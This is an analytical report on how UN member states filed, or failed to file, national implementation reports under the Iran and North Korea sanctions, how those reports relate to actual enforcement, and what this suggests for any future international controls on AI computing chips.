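# Missing national reports on UN sanctions against Iran and North Korea, and what they imply for controls on AI computing power

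## The duty to carry out sanctions and the duty to report

The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and on Iran two months later, over its uranium enrichment. It banned trade with both countries in arms and in nuclear and missile goods, and eventually banned much of North Korea's other trade. It also asked every UN member to report in writing on the laws and other measures it was using to carry out the sanctions. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023), a study for the Geneva research institute Small Arms Survey, reviewed every report filed on North Korea up to October 2022 and found that 62 of 192 member states, excluding North Korea itself, had filed none.

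Such an account is usually called a national implementation report. The UN has few other ways of learning what happens inside a member state, since it has no customs officers or bank supervisors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *North Korea Sanctions* (2015) that the UN did not know how far its members were implementing the measures. Any future UN controls on the chips that train AI systems would probably rely on the same kind of report, so the sanctions record is one of the few sources of evidence on how well such reporting works.

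### What the Charter binds states to do

The duty to carry out UN sanctions comes from two articles of the UN Charter. Article 41 lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade or communications. The Council cites this article when it imposes sanctions, although the word "sanctions" does not appear in it. Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's "decisions", which leaves it open to argument whether they must also do what the Council merely asks.

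The Security Council can bind governments, but it cannot directly bind a shipping agent in Manila or a bank in Frankfurt, so each state has to turn a resolution into rules that its own officials and companies must obey. The Council adopted resolution 2270, a major tightening of the North Korea sanctions, on 2 March 2016. In June, the Philippine Bureau of Customs sent the text to its division chiefs and port collectors in *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270 (2016)*, with a summary of the provisions that concerned customs work. Germany and the other members of the European Union put the sanctions into effect jointly, through EU measures. Other states may need a new statute, a licensing rule or a change to the shipping register.

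That is the duty to implement, and nobody seriously disputes that it is binding. The duty to report is separate. Small Arms Survey's *Background Information* on sanctions lists both, along with a general duty to cooperate with UN sanctions bodies. A government can fulfil either without the other. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) on North Korea, the investigators assigned to the sanctions, noted that more states were filing reports but that implementation still lagged far behind what was necessary.

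States also send the UN incident reports, which are easy to confuse with implementation reports. An incident report covers a single event, such as a violation, an inspection or a seizure. After Panama stopped the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang* and found Cuban arms under thousands of bags of sugar, it reported the incident to the UN committee in charge. An implementation report from Panama would instead describe the laws and procedures that let its officers search the ship.

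### The committees and the panels

The Council creates a committee for each set of sanctions to read national reports on its behalf. Each committee is usually known by the number of its founding resolution. The 1718 Committee oversees the sanctions on North Korea, and the 1737 Committee did the same for Iran. All fifteen Council members sit on the 1718 Committee and, according to the UN Security Council's page on its work, they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a step. The committee examines reports from states and asks them for information. It also rules on exemptions, adds people and companies to the sanctions list, acts on alleged violations and reports to the Council every 90 days.

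Much of this happens in writing. The 1737 Committee held no meetings between mid-June and early September 2009, according to the UN Security Council's *Chairman's 90-day report to the Security Council* (2009). It worked instead by "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a set deadline.

Diplomats on a sanctions committee have neither the time nor the training to trace front companies, so the UN Security Council turned to outside specialists. In *Resolution 1874* (2009), it asked the Secretary-General to appoint a Panel of Experts of up to seven people for North Korea, and it later added an eighth. The experts came from fields such as customs, finance, shipping and missile technology. They were to gather and analyze information on how states were applying the sanctions, particularly on cases of non-compliance, and recommend improvements. The Iran committee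 got its own panel in 2010.

The panels had no enforcement power. According to GAO, the North Korea panel relied on governments to answer its questions and let it visit. It used implementation reports to study how states were applying the sanctions and where they were struggling, while the committee used them to find gaps and identify countries that needed a visit or help. The North Korea panel's mandate expired on 30 April 2024, and the committee has continued without it.

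### How a report travels, and what it should contain

To prepare its report, a government has to get answers from every body with a role in sanctions. The Small Arms Survey's *Arms Embargo Self-Assessment Tool* advises the official with overall responsibility, the "national focal point", to start by identifying these bodies. Its list includes the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, finance, justice, trade and industry, and home affairs, as well as various agencies.

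The country sends the finished text to its mission in New York, which forwards it to the committee's chair with a letter or a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note written in the third person. *Report of Germany on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2397* (Permanent Mission of Germany to the United Nations, 2018) has the usual form, with a paragraph of compliments to the chair and the substance in an annex. The UN then publishes the report on the committee's website. The committee tells the Council how many reports have come in but, as Atwood and colleagues point out, does not comment on their quality.

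The 1718 Committee publishes guidelines for states unsure what to write in their reports. The UN Security Council lists them as Implementation Assistance Notice No. 2, dated 24 April 2018, which replaced a 2011 version. The notice includes a voluntary checklist where a state indicates whether it has adopted concrete measures, procedures, legislation, regulations or policies to meet the specific requirements of the resolutions. The committee asks states to describe these "in detail". For example, an entry on the arms embargo should let a reader find the national law that makes an unlicensed shipment an offence.

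Filling in the report properly is a large job because the sanctions involve many parts of government. States must inspect cargo going to or from North Korea and remove North Korean ships from their registers. They must close branches of North Korean banks and limit each North Korean diplomat to one bank account. They must refuse work permits to North Korean nationals, suspend most scientific cooperation, and stop imports of coal, seafood, textiles and statues. A complete report would need information from the customs service, the bank supervisor, the maritime registry, the labor ministry and probably the universities. But the committee also counts reports that are only half a page long.

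### "Decides" and "calls upon"

Eight of the North Korea resolutions and four of the Iran resolutions contain a reporting paragraph. Each sets its own deadline, counted from the day of adoption, so there is no annual reporting cycle. The table gives the wording of these paragraphs for the resolutions up to 2013.

| Resolution | Target | Reporting paragraph | Verb | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
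| 1718 (October 2006) | North Korea | 11 | calls upon | 30 days |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Iran | 19 | decides | 60 days |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Iran | 8 | calls upon | 60 days |
| 1803 (March 2008) | Iran | 13 | calls upon | 60 days |
| 1874 (June 2009) | North Korea | 22 | calls upon | 45 days |
| 1929 (June 2010) | Iran | 31 | calls upon | 60 days |
| 2094 (March 2013) | North Korea | 25 | calls upon | 90 days |

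Five later North Korea resolutions kept the 90-day deadline: 2270 (paragraph 40) and 2321 (paragraph 36) in 2016, and 2371 (paragraph 18), 2375 (paragraph 19) and 2397 (paragraph 17) in 2017. The wording appears to become stronger in the three from 2017, where the reporting paragraph opens with "Decides". If that is right, the Council moved from a request to a firm order on North Korea, whereas on Iran it began with a firm order and later softened it.

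Even governments that take reporting seriously sometimes report late. Resolution 2397 of 22 December 2017 gave states 90 days to report, until 22 March 2018, and Germany's report is dated 9 April. Reports under resolution 2321 were due at the end of February 2017. *Report of China on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2321* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2017) is dated 15 March. Canada's mission wrote on 2 March that its report would follow (*Note verbale dated 2 March 2017 from the Permanent Mission of Canada*). Delays of a few weeks do little harm, but they suggest that foreign ministries do not treat the deadlines as strict.

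Informed readers differ on whether a state that never files a report is breaking the law. Atwood and colleagues say the states that have never reported are "not meeting their legal obligations". GAO was more careful. It wrote that all UN members are required to implement the sanctions, but that the UN "calls upon" them to report. It describes the missing reports as an impediment to the sanctions but does not call them a breach.

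The two accounts differ partly because of when they were written. When GAO was writing in 2015, the only North Korea reporting paragraphs were those in resolutions 1718, 1874 and 2094, all of which say "calls upon". Atwood and colleagues could also consider the 2017 resolutions. The 62 states that have never reported did not report under those either, so if the 2017 paragraphs do say "decides", the claim of a legal breach holds for all 62, however the older paragraphs are read. The claim also holds for any state that did not report under the first Iran resolution.

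The argument is closer for the older paragraphs. The best evidence for GAO's reading is in resolution 1874. In paragraph 22 the Council "calls upon" states to file implementation reports. In paragraph 15 it "requires" any state that inspects or seizes a suspect cargo to report promptly, and in paragraph 16 it "requires" a report from any state that asks to search a ship and is refused by the country where the ship is registered. In paragraph 10 it "decides" that states shall notify the committee at least five days before selling small arms to North Korea. The drafters clearly knew how to make a duty binding, but worded paragraph 22 as a request. The Iran texts show a similar pattern. The 1737 Committee's annual report (UN Security Council, 2009) records that states had to send a written account of certain cargo inspections within five working days, and there too the verb is "requires". Paragraph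 22 also covers some financial measures that the Council had only called upon states to take, and it would be strange if a state had to report on steps it was free not to take.

However, the phrase "calls upon" does not by itself settle whether reporting is mandatory. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions behind it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the general circumstances. The Court then treated a paragraph as binding even though it only "called upon" states to refrain from certain dealings with South Africa. The Council adopted its North Korea sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace, and this supports a duty to report. UN practice also supported a duty from the start. *SCA/6/06(9)*, an entry in the Council document archive of the independent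 research group Security Council Report, describes an early note to member states as concerning "the need to report" within thirty days of resolution 1718.

On balance, GAO's reading seems better for the resolutions up to 2013, mainly because "requires" and "calls upon" appear so close together in the same text, but this conclusion is tentative.

### What happens to a state that stays silent

A state that does not report breaches the UN Charter if reporting is an obligation, and the committee can tell it so in writing. If reporting is only a request, the state is acting lawfully, and the committee can only remind, persuade and offer help. The state must carry out the sanctions in either case, so treating the reporting paragraph as optional does not give a government any more freedom to trade with North Korea.

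The two readings differ little in practice, because none of the reporting paragraphs names a consequence for failing to file. From resolution 1874 onward, the North Korea texts provide for further reports "upon request by the Committee", so the committee could ask a state again. But this provision allows only a request, and the committee needs consensus to act.

The Council doesn't penalize governments that never respond to it, but the same sanctions are stricter about ship inspections. If a ship is suspected of carrying banned cargo, and its flag state neither consents to a search at sea nor sends the ship to a port for inspection, the committee must consider putting the ship on the sanctions list. If the committee lists the ship, the flag state must immediately remove it from its register, and the owner can lose the use of it.

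One episode from the Iran sanctions suggests that a legal duty may have little effect without a penalty behind it. In 2009 the 1737 Committee wrote to states involved in a transfer of arms-related material out of Iran, which the UN Security Council had banned. The letters reminded the governments of their Charter obligation to carry out Council decisions. The committee's chairman told the Council that none of them had replied by September, even though the letters concerned a specific violation, which is far more serious than a late report.

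Stronger wording has not obviously produced more reports either. Resolution 2397 required states to send home most North Koreans earning income in their territory and to file a midterm report on the repatriations by March 2019. Later that year, the panel had received only 37 reports. Many states probably had no North Korean workers and saw nothing to report, so the low count probably overstates noncompliance. Even so, it offers little evidence that changing "calls upon" to "shall" would by itself get most states to report.

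The Council was more specific about one kind of report. Paragraph 4 of UN Security Council resolution 2397 requires any state that provides crude oil to North Korea to tell the committee every 90 days how much it has sent. The clause specifies who must report, what figure to give and when the next report is due. The requirement for a general implementation report specifies none of these after the first deadline passes, so it is much easier to forget.

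### The AI case is hypothetical

In the comparison with AI, an AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Computing power, or "compute", is how much calculation a stock of these chips can do in a given time. An AI compute regime would be a set of binding international rules on who may buy, host and use AI chips in large numbers.

No UN regime of that kind exists as of December 2026. Individual governments restrict chip exports under their own laws, but the Security Council has not told states to control AI chips as a class. The closest measure in force is a "catch-all" clause in the North Korea sanctions, which requires states to block any item they judge could contribute to the country's nuclear or missile programs. That would presumably cover AI chips shipped to North Korea. It does not cover chips going anywhere else, or a customer who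 rents them over a network.

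## How many states reported and how many never did

Figures on sanctions reporting are hard to compare because some are counts of reports and others are counts of states. The two sanctions committees give the number of reports received on each resolution, GAO counted states, and Atwood and colleagues counted both. The number 111 can be confusing because it appears in two unrelated counts. In 2010, 111 of the UN's 192 members had never filed a report on North Korea, and at the end of 2018, the 1718 Committee had 111 reports on resolution 2270 alone.

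The most useful figure for judging a reporting system is probably the number of non-reporting states, those that have filed no implementation report on any resolution in the regime. Partial reporters have reported on only some of the resolutions. Neither category accounts for lateness, so a state that files eight years late counts the same as one that files on time.

### How combined reports and addenda change the totals

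Many states cover several resolutions in one document, known as a combined report. According to GAO's country list, 31 states had done so on North Korea by April 2015. States also send addenda, which correct or extend an earlier report. The 1737 Committee counted a combined report toward the total for every resolution it covered, and seems to have left addenda out. Atwood and colleagues instead counted a combined report once, and counted each separately submitted addendum or correction as a further report.

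The choice of method matters a good deal for individual states. An annex to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2013), which covers 2012, lists every state that had reported on Iran. Russia had filed a report on each of the four resolutions and an addendum to each report, while Turkmenistan had sent a single report covering all four. The committee's method gives each state four reports, whereas the method of Atwood and colleagues would give Russia eight and Turkmenistan one.

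Combined reports can also be classified in different ways. GAO lists Iceland, Ireland and Monaco as having reported on resolution 1874 but not on resolution 1718, but Atwood and colleagues write that every European state except Bosnia and Herzegovina has reported on 1718. The three states may have filed after GAO's count, more than eight years late, or the two studies may have classified the same documents differently.

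Committee totals also include the European Union, which is not a UN member. The 1737 Committee had received 92 reports on its first resolution by the end of 2010, 91 from states and one from the EU, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2010) and its attached table.

The committee withheld a report from publication if the state asked, and the Iran table lists Thailand's first two reports only as "not published". Atwood and colleagues relied on public information, so they could have missed confidential reports on North Korea. They probably missed few, since Thailand is the only state with that note in the Iran table.

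The counts also depend on whether they include the sanctioned country. GAO wrote that 158 of 193 UN members had failed to report on at least one of the three North Korea resolutions then in force, and that 94 of those had filed nothing. Its country list has 95 blank rows, including North Korea's, so GAO seems to have counted North Korea in the 158 but not in the 94. Without North Korea, the figures are 157 and 94 out of 192.

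### North Korea

By April 2007, five months after the first deadline, 68 states and the EU had reported to the 1718 Committee, and 123 states had not. The number of non-reporting states fell to 111 in 2010, 94 in April 2015 and 62 in October 2022. The decline averaged roughly four states a year in each interval, but the data are too sparse to show whether it was steady or came in bursts.

By 2015, 98 UN members, or just over half, had filed a report on at least one of the three resolutions, according to GAO's country list. Of these, 35 had reported on all three and 63 on only some of them. GAO wrote in its summary that fewer than half of members had reported, which is true only if states that reported on some of the resolutions are excluded.

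All but two of the 63 partial reporters lacked a report on resolution 2094, the newest at the time. They included states that were neither poor nor badly organized, such as Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, which had reported on both earlier resolutions. Some of these governments may have thought their earlier reports said enough.

The table shows how many reports states had submitted under each North Korea resolution, and how long after the deadline they were counted. The first three rows are counts of states from GAO's list. The other five are report totals from the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018).

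| Resolution | Date of count | Time since deadline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | April 2015 | 8 years 5 months | 92 states |
| 1874 (2009) | April 2015 | 5 years 9 months | 80 states |
| 2094 (2013) | April 2015 | 1 year 10 months | 37 states |
| 2270 (2016) | December 2018 | 2 years 7 months | 111 reports |
| 2321 (2016) | December 2018 | 1 year 10 months | 102 reports |
| 2371 (2017) | December 2018 | 1 year 2 months | 84 reports |
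| 2375 (2017) | December 2018 | 1 year 1 month | 83 reports |
| 2397 (2017) | December 2018 | 9 months | 66 reports |

Older resolutions have had more time to collect late reports, so the fairest comparison is between resolutions at the same age. Resolution 2094 had reports from 37 states 22 months after its deadline, while resolution 2321 had 102 reports at the same point. The second figure is for reports rather than states, but that explains almost none of the increase, since Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* gives 101 member states for resolution 2321 in August 2018.

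Late reports kept arriving, but slowly. Between August and December 2018, the total for resolution 2270 rose by one, and the total for resolution 2397 rose from 60 to 66. A state that had not reported within two years of a deadline was evidently unlikely to do so in any given month. But late reports added up over a longer period. By October 2022, 63 states had reported on resolution 2094, so 26 of them were at least 22 months late.

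### The Small Arms Survey count

The study by Atwood and colleagues is the most complete count of national reports on North Korea. It covers all 670 reports submitted by October 2022, using the submission dates on the committee's website. The researchers compared each state's reporting record with its region, income, political stability and reporting under other arms agreements. They generally did not assess the reports' content.

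Of the 130 states that had reported, 69 had covered at least seven of the eight resolutions and 61 had covered between one and six. The largest group was therefore the states with complete or almost complete records, followed by those that had never reported.

The number of reports a state submitted is a poor guide to how many resolutions it covered. Of the 670 reports, 154 dealt with more than one resolution. Ten states covered seven or eight resolutions in only one or two reports, while four states used seven or eight reports to cover four to six resolutions. About 68 percent of reports came in after 2016, more because regular reporters were responding to the many new resolutions than because other states began reporting.

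Some states have caught up quickly by covering several resolutions in one report. GAO's April 2015 list showed no reports from El Salvador, Eritrea, Mozambique, Sudan or Togo. By October 2022 each had reported on all eight resolutions, including three whose deadlines had passed long before. Namibia covered six resolutions in its first and only report, in 2017. A state with no reports in one count can have a full record in the next, although a report filed a decade late is of little use for monitoring the intervening years.

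The latest full count seems to date from October 2022, and some of the 62 may have reported since then. The Panel of Experts' regular updates on reports received ended after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

### Where the non-reporting states are

Atwood and colleagues count non-reporting states by region for October 2022. The table adds two earlier counts, made by sorting the states on GAO's list and the 1737 Committee's lists into the same regions. Each column leaves out the country under sanctions.

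| Region | States | No report on North Korea, April 2015 | No report on North Korea, October 2022 | No report on Iran, end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 47 | 30 | 43 |
| Americas | 35 | 21 | 15 | 19 |
| Asia | 46 | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| Europe | 43 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Oceania | 14 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 192 | 94 | 62 | 89 |

Africa has the most non-reporting states but improved the most. Of the 32 states that first reported on North Korea between the two counts, 17 are African. Oceania has the highest share of non-reporting states, at 10 of 14, and barely changed. Its only new reporter was Vanuatu, which submitted one report, on resolution 2270. The Marshall Islands has also reported once, on resolution 1718, and only Australia and New Zealand have reported on every resolution.

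Reporting varies widely within regions. In North Africa, Libya is the only state that has never reported on North Korea. In West and Central Africa, fewer than a third of states have reported, compared with half of those in East Africa and three of the five in southern Africa. In the Americas, the Caribbean has the most non-reporting states, while Brazil, Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico have covered all eight resolutions. Atwood and colleagues also found that poorer and more fragile states report less, and that states with very large ports report more than others in their region.

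European countries make up 22 percent of the 192 states but have sent 44 percent of the reports, while African countries make up 28 percent and have sent 8 percent. A committee that relied on these reports would know much more about how sanctions work in practice in Europe than in Africa. This is a serious gap, because North Korean entities have been active in 38 African countries, according to an analysis of the panel's reports that Atwood and colleagues cite.

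Proximity to North Korea also seems to affect reporting, but only for the closest states. The seven nearest have each submitted between nine and 15 reports and covered all eight resolutions. Of the next 13, only two have covered seven or more resolutions, and three have never reported.

### Iran

Reporting on Iran started fast and then slowed. The 1737 Committee had received 73 reports by June 2007, four months after the first deadline, and 87 on resolution 1737 by December. The total took three more years to reach 92. The committee put the total at 96 for 2011 and again for 2012.

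| Resolution | Reports by end of 2010 | Reports by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 (2006) | 92 | 96 |
| 1747 (2007) | 79 | 85 |
| 1803 (2008) | 68 | 79 |
| 1929 (2010) | 45 | 80 |

Reports on the newest resolution, 1929, increased the most, from 45 at the end of 2010 to 77 a year later and 80 at the end of 2012. Most of these came from governments that had already reported on an earlier resolution.

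It is tempting to subtract 96 from 192 and conclude that 96 states never reported on Iran. That would be wrong, because the figure of 96 refers only to the first resolution. Jamaica, Namibia, San Marino, Sri Lanka and Uruguay skipped that resolution but reported on a later one. The committee's annex for 2012 names every state with a report on at least one of the four resolutions, so it gives a better answer:

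- UN members at the end of 2012, without Iran: 193 − 1 = 192
- States named in the annex, without the EU: 103
- Non-reporting states: 192 − 103 = 89

The annex also suggests that the committee's total of 96 for resolution 1737 is slightly too low. If five of the 103 states did not report on that resolution, then 98 did, and including the EU brings the total to 99. Armenia and Turkmenistan filed for the first time in 2012, with combined reports on all four resolutions, but the committee's total did not change that year. The committee probably left a few combined reports out of its total for resolution 1737. Its total for resolution 1803 matches the annex.

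The error does not affect the trend. Only one state reported in 2013, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2013). That state was Saudi Arabia, which was already counted as a reporting state. The number of non-reporting states therefore stayed at 89, even though the committee held an open briefing that year where it offered help with national reports, and its panel visited more than 30 countries.

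### Comparing the two regimes

The two regimes had similar numbers of non-reporting states before 2016. At the end of 2012, two and a half years after the last Iran resolution, 89 states had never reported on Iran. In April 2015, two years after resolution 2094, 94 had never reported on North Korea.

Most of the states that had not reported on Iran had not reported on North Korea either. Excluding those two countries, 77 states had reported on neither regime, 41 of them African. Sixteen states had reported on Iran but not on North Korea, among them Bangladesh, Ghana, Iraq and Oman. Eleven had done the reverse, including Chile, Mongolia and Uganda. If each government had decided separately whether each set of sanctions concerned it, the lists would probably differ more. The overlap suggests that whether a government reports depends more on how it handles UN paperwork in general than on its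 relations with the sanctioned country.

States that reported on Iran were more thorough than those that reported on North Korea. By the end of 2012, 63 states had reported on all four Iran resolutions and 40 on only some. In 2015, 35 had reported on all the North Korea resolutions and 63 on only some, even though there were just three to cover. Timing may be one reason. The first three Iran resolutions came within 15 months, so a foreign ministry could reuse much of its last report. The first three North Korea resolutions were spread over more than six years, long enough for the officials who wrote the first report to have left their posts.

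After 2015, the Council set no new reporting deadlines under the original Iran sanctions, which it ended in January 2016. In 2016 and 2017 it set five new deadlines for the North Korea sanctions, and the number of reports rose again. The Iran figures suggest that states largely stop filing within about three years once new deadlines stop. The last North Korea deadline of this kind passed in March 2018, so the current number of non-reporting states may still be close to 62.

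Nearly all states have reported under Resolution 1540, however, so a high rate of non-reporting is not inevitable. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups and asks for national reports. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported, according to the United Nations (2025). Eight had not, so at least 54 of the 62 states that had never reported on North Korea by 2022 have sent the UN a report on a closely related subject. They had more than 20 years to do so, which probably explains part of the difference.

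## What a report proves about implementation

A count of missing reports is evidence about enforcement only if reporting and enforcement go together, and often they don't. Japan has reported on every North Korea resolution and has strong trade controls. China has also reported on every one, yet North Korea has evaded the sanctions there more than anywhere else in Asia. Zambia had filed nothing by October 2022, although it had a law covering some of what the sanctions require. Libya had filed nothing either, and its trade controls are among the weakest in the world.

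Those four countries illustrate the four possible combinations of reporting and implementation. The categories are rough, because a country can enforce one part of the sanctions while breaking another, and a country that passes a law still has to enforce it.

### What governments write in their reports

Many reports contain almost nothing that a reader could check. Atwood and colleagues quote stock phrases, such as a state's claim to have "taken all measures required in the relevant Security Council resolutions to ensure their implementation". A government could write that whether it had a well-staffed licensing office or no export controls at all, so the sentence shows little more than that somebody in the foreign ministry knew about the resolution.

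Other reports are longer but still don't explain how the government implements the sanctions. Some governments name a law without explaining how it gives effect to the sanctions, and others list the disarmament treaties they have joined instead. Several say they have set up a body to oversee implementation but give few details of what it does. Many describe sending the resolutions to ministries and agencies, though according to Atwood and colleagues this seldom goes beyond sharing information. States that have no dealings with North Korea often say so and leave most of the committee's checklist unanswered.

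The better reports name specific rules. In their reports on resolution 1718, Japan and the United States described the domestic regulations that banned or restricted the relevant goods, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Slow on Iranian, NK Sanctions*. Their reports on Iran were about as detailed. Egypt told the 1737 Committee that it "does not supply" restricted items to Iran, but listed no export regulations. Egypt's statement may well have been true, but the committee could not tell from it whether an Egyptian company would have broken the law by making such a sale.

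The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017) recorded some improvement in a few later reports. In those reports, governments described cutting the staff of North Korean embassies, limiting each embassy to one bank account and stopping North Korea from using its embassy buildings for business. Measures like these are fairly easy to verify, since an investigator can ask the bank whether it closed an embassy's second account.

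A report can also be evidence that a state has not yet implemented the sanctions. Of the 68 states that had reported on North Korea by April 2007, 31 said they already had the relevant legislation, while 37, more than half, said they were still making progress. By contrast, 51 of the 58 states that reported on Iran said their laws were in place. An admission that work is unfinished is probably more useful to a committee than a general claim of full compliance, because it gives the committee something to follow up.

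### Violations in countries that report

China and Russia have both reported to the 1718 Committee on all eight resolutions. Atwood and colleagues describe China's ten reports as often detailed. They also cite an analysis by RAND, a US research institute, of the Panel of Experts' findings from 2010 to 2021. It identified more than 540 entities involved in sanctions evasion in 31 of Asia's 48 countries, and found far more activity in China than in any other Asian country. A later RAND study, *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025), found that China and Russia together accounted for just over half of the evasion activities detected worldwide between 2010 and 2022.

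These figures count the cases the panel detected, so they depend on where it looked and who gave it information. China also borders North Korea and is its main trading partner, so even a diligent Chinese customs service would miss more shipments than a diligent one in Portugal. A high count therefore doesn't show that China stops a smaller share of illegal trade than other countries do.

Other evidence suggests that geography doesn't explain the whole problem. The Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion* cites figures for 2020 from Alex Wong, a former US deputy special representative for North Korea. US vessels observed ships carrying banned goods, mostly coal, from North Korea to China 555 times, and Chinese-flagged coal barges sailing into North Korea 155 times. The Security Council had banned all North Korean coal exports in 2017, in a resolution that China reported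 on. Coal barges are difficult to hide, so the Chinese authorities probably noticed them.

China has shown that it can restrict trade with North Korea. It suspended coal imports from the country in February 2017, and the UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea then rerouted coal to other countries, including Malaysia and Vietnam. In *Paper Tigers*, a commentary for 38 North, a US website on North Korea, a former US sanctions official argued that China and Russia have the expertise and bureaucracy to investigate violations if they choose to. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alleged Sanctions Violations of UNSC Resolutions on North Korea for 2019/2020* lists no action by China to remedy any of the alleged violations.

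China's account is also difficult to check from outside. According to the National Committee on North Korea's *China-DPRK Trade*, Beijing has at times left strategically important items out of its trade statistics, most notably oil exports. Readers therefore could not always compare China's sanctions reports with published figures for its oil exports.

China and Russia are extreme cases, but evasion is common in countries that report. Mallory and colleagues found North Korean sanctions evasion in close to 140 countries. Only 62 states had never reported by October 2022, so even if all 62 were among those countries, about 70 or more of the others must have filed at least one report. Some cases came to light because officials stopped a shipment, so evasion in a country doesn't always mean that its government failed.

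In 2016 Egypt seized the ship *Jie Shun* and found 30,000 North Korean rocket-propelled grenades under a cargo of iron ore. 38 North's *A Familiar Story* calls this the largest seizure of ammunition in the history of the sanctions. At the same time, the panel was investigating Egypt's own purchase of ballistic missile-related goods from North Korea. Egypt has reported on at least six of the eight resolutions, but that record would not have helped anyone predict the seizure or the purchase.

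Governments that file reports don't necessarily answer questions, either. 38 North lists China, Malaysia, Namibia and Uganda among the countries that had left some of the panel's enquiries unanswered in early 2017. Malaysia has since completed a full set of reports, and Uganda has filed more than any other low-income country. Five years later, the UN Panel of Experts (2022) still complained of "patchy engagement" by some member states. An answer about a named company or ship is probably better evidence of cooperation than a general report, because the government can't prepare it from a template.

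### Laws in countries that don't report

Zambia passed an Anti-terrorism and Non-proliferation Act in 2018. Atwood and colleagues judge that it covers some of the measures on the 1718 Committee's checklist, so Zambia could have filled in part of a report. In early 2020 the Small Arms Survey held a workshop to help several Zambian ministries prepare one, but Zambia still had not filed by October 2022. Zambia had therefore taken some action without reporting it, though the law doesn't show that Zambian officials have ever used it against a North Korean shipment.

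A law can be in force for years before a state tells the committee about it. Namibia's act on terrorism and proliferation came into force in July 2014, but the government first mentioned it to the committee in its 2017 report. Someone checking the committee's website in 2016 would have found Namibia among the non-reporting states, with no sign that it had such a law.

Having the law did not mean that Namibia was complying, though. The panel had asked about construction in Namibia, including work on military facilities, by Mansudae Overseas Group, a North Korean company under sanctions. Namibia had pledged to end the work, but according to 38 North, by early 2017 it had not told the panel whether it would. For about three years, Namibia had a suitable law, no report and a sanctioned company building on its territory. It would have been wrong to infer from the missing report that Namibia lacked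 a suitable law, but reasonable to suspect that enforcement was weak.

Libya is the clearest example of a country with neither reports nor adequate controls. Atwood and colleagues place it among the 25 most fragile states in the world. Given Libya's rival authorities and damaged institutions, a missing report is hardly surprising, and an outsider would learn little from it beyond what is already in the news.

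### Comparing reports with an independent index

A few cases can show that reporting and implementation sometimes diverge, but not how often. Estimating that requires a measure of national controls that doesn't depend on reports to the sanctions committees. The best available seems to be *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. It scores 200 countries and territories on how well they control trade in goods useful for nuclear weapons and other military programs. It uses 104 indicators and information gathered in 2022 and 2023, close to the date of the last full count of North Korea reports.

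A country can earn up to 1,300 points, including 200 for its legislation and 400 for enforcement. The index also deducts points, so a score can be negative. The table compares the scores of seven countries with their reporting on North Korea.

| Country | Resolutions reported on by October 2022 | Overall rank | Legislation (out of 200) | Enforcement (out of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8 | 18 | 191 | 352 |
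| China | 8 | 94 | 197 | 58 |
| Sudan | 8 | 184 | 69 | −18 |
| Namibia | 6 | 99 | 109 | 154 |
| Bangladesh | 0 | 66 | 130 | 219 |
| Zambia | 0 | 108 | 80 | 168 |
| Libya | 0 | 192 | 52 | 20 |

China scores slightly higher than Japan for legislation on this measure, but its enforcement score is about a sixth of Japan's. This fits China's sanctions reports, which can describe a thorough set of rules accurately and still give a poor idea of what happens at the ports. Zambia's enforcement score is almost three times China's, but this probably reflects the index's design more than Zambia's enforcement, since a country with little sensitive trade has fewer opportunities to lose points.

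The scores match the reporting record well at the top of the index but much less well lower down. Albright and colleagues sorted the countries statistically into four groups by score. All 41 countries in the highest group have reported on North Korea at least once. But the lowest group, of 38, includes Eritrea, Mozambique and Sudan, which have each reported on all eight resolutions.

The countries whose records appear in the study by Atwood and colleagues allow a rough test. The study names 26 of the 46 states that had reported on all eight resolutions, and 23 of the 62 that had reported on none. A country with a score above 650 earned more than half of the available points.

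| Group | Countries identified | Scored above 650 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on all eight resolutions | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| Never reported | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| All countries and territories in the index | 200 | 79 | 40% |

Bangladesh is the only non-reporting state in the sample with a score above 650. On these figures, a missing record is a fairly good sign of weak trade controls, but a complete record is only a slight sign of strong ones. The sample is not random. Most of the full reporters left out of it are probably European, and including them would raise the first percentage. Most of the non-reporting states left out are African or Caribbean, and a few of those may also have good scores.

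Wealth and administrative capacity probably explain much of this pattern, because they help a government both to write reports and to run a licensing system. If so, the gap should be smaller among countries in similar circumstances, as it is in Africa. The median score is 494 for the 15 African countries that the study identifies as having reported at least once and 378 for six that have not, a gap of 116 points. Worldwide, the medians for the two groups in the table are about 728 and 416, a gap of about 312. Zambia, with 518 points, scores higher than nine of the 15 African reporters, including Togo, which has reported on every resolution.

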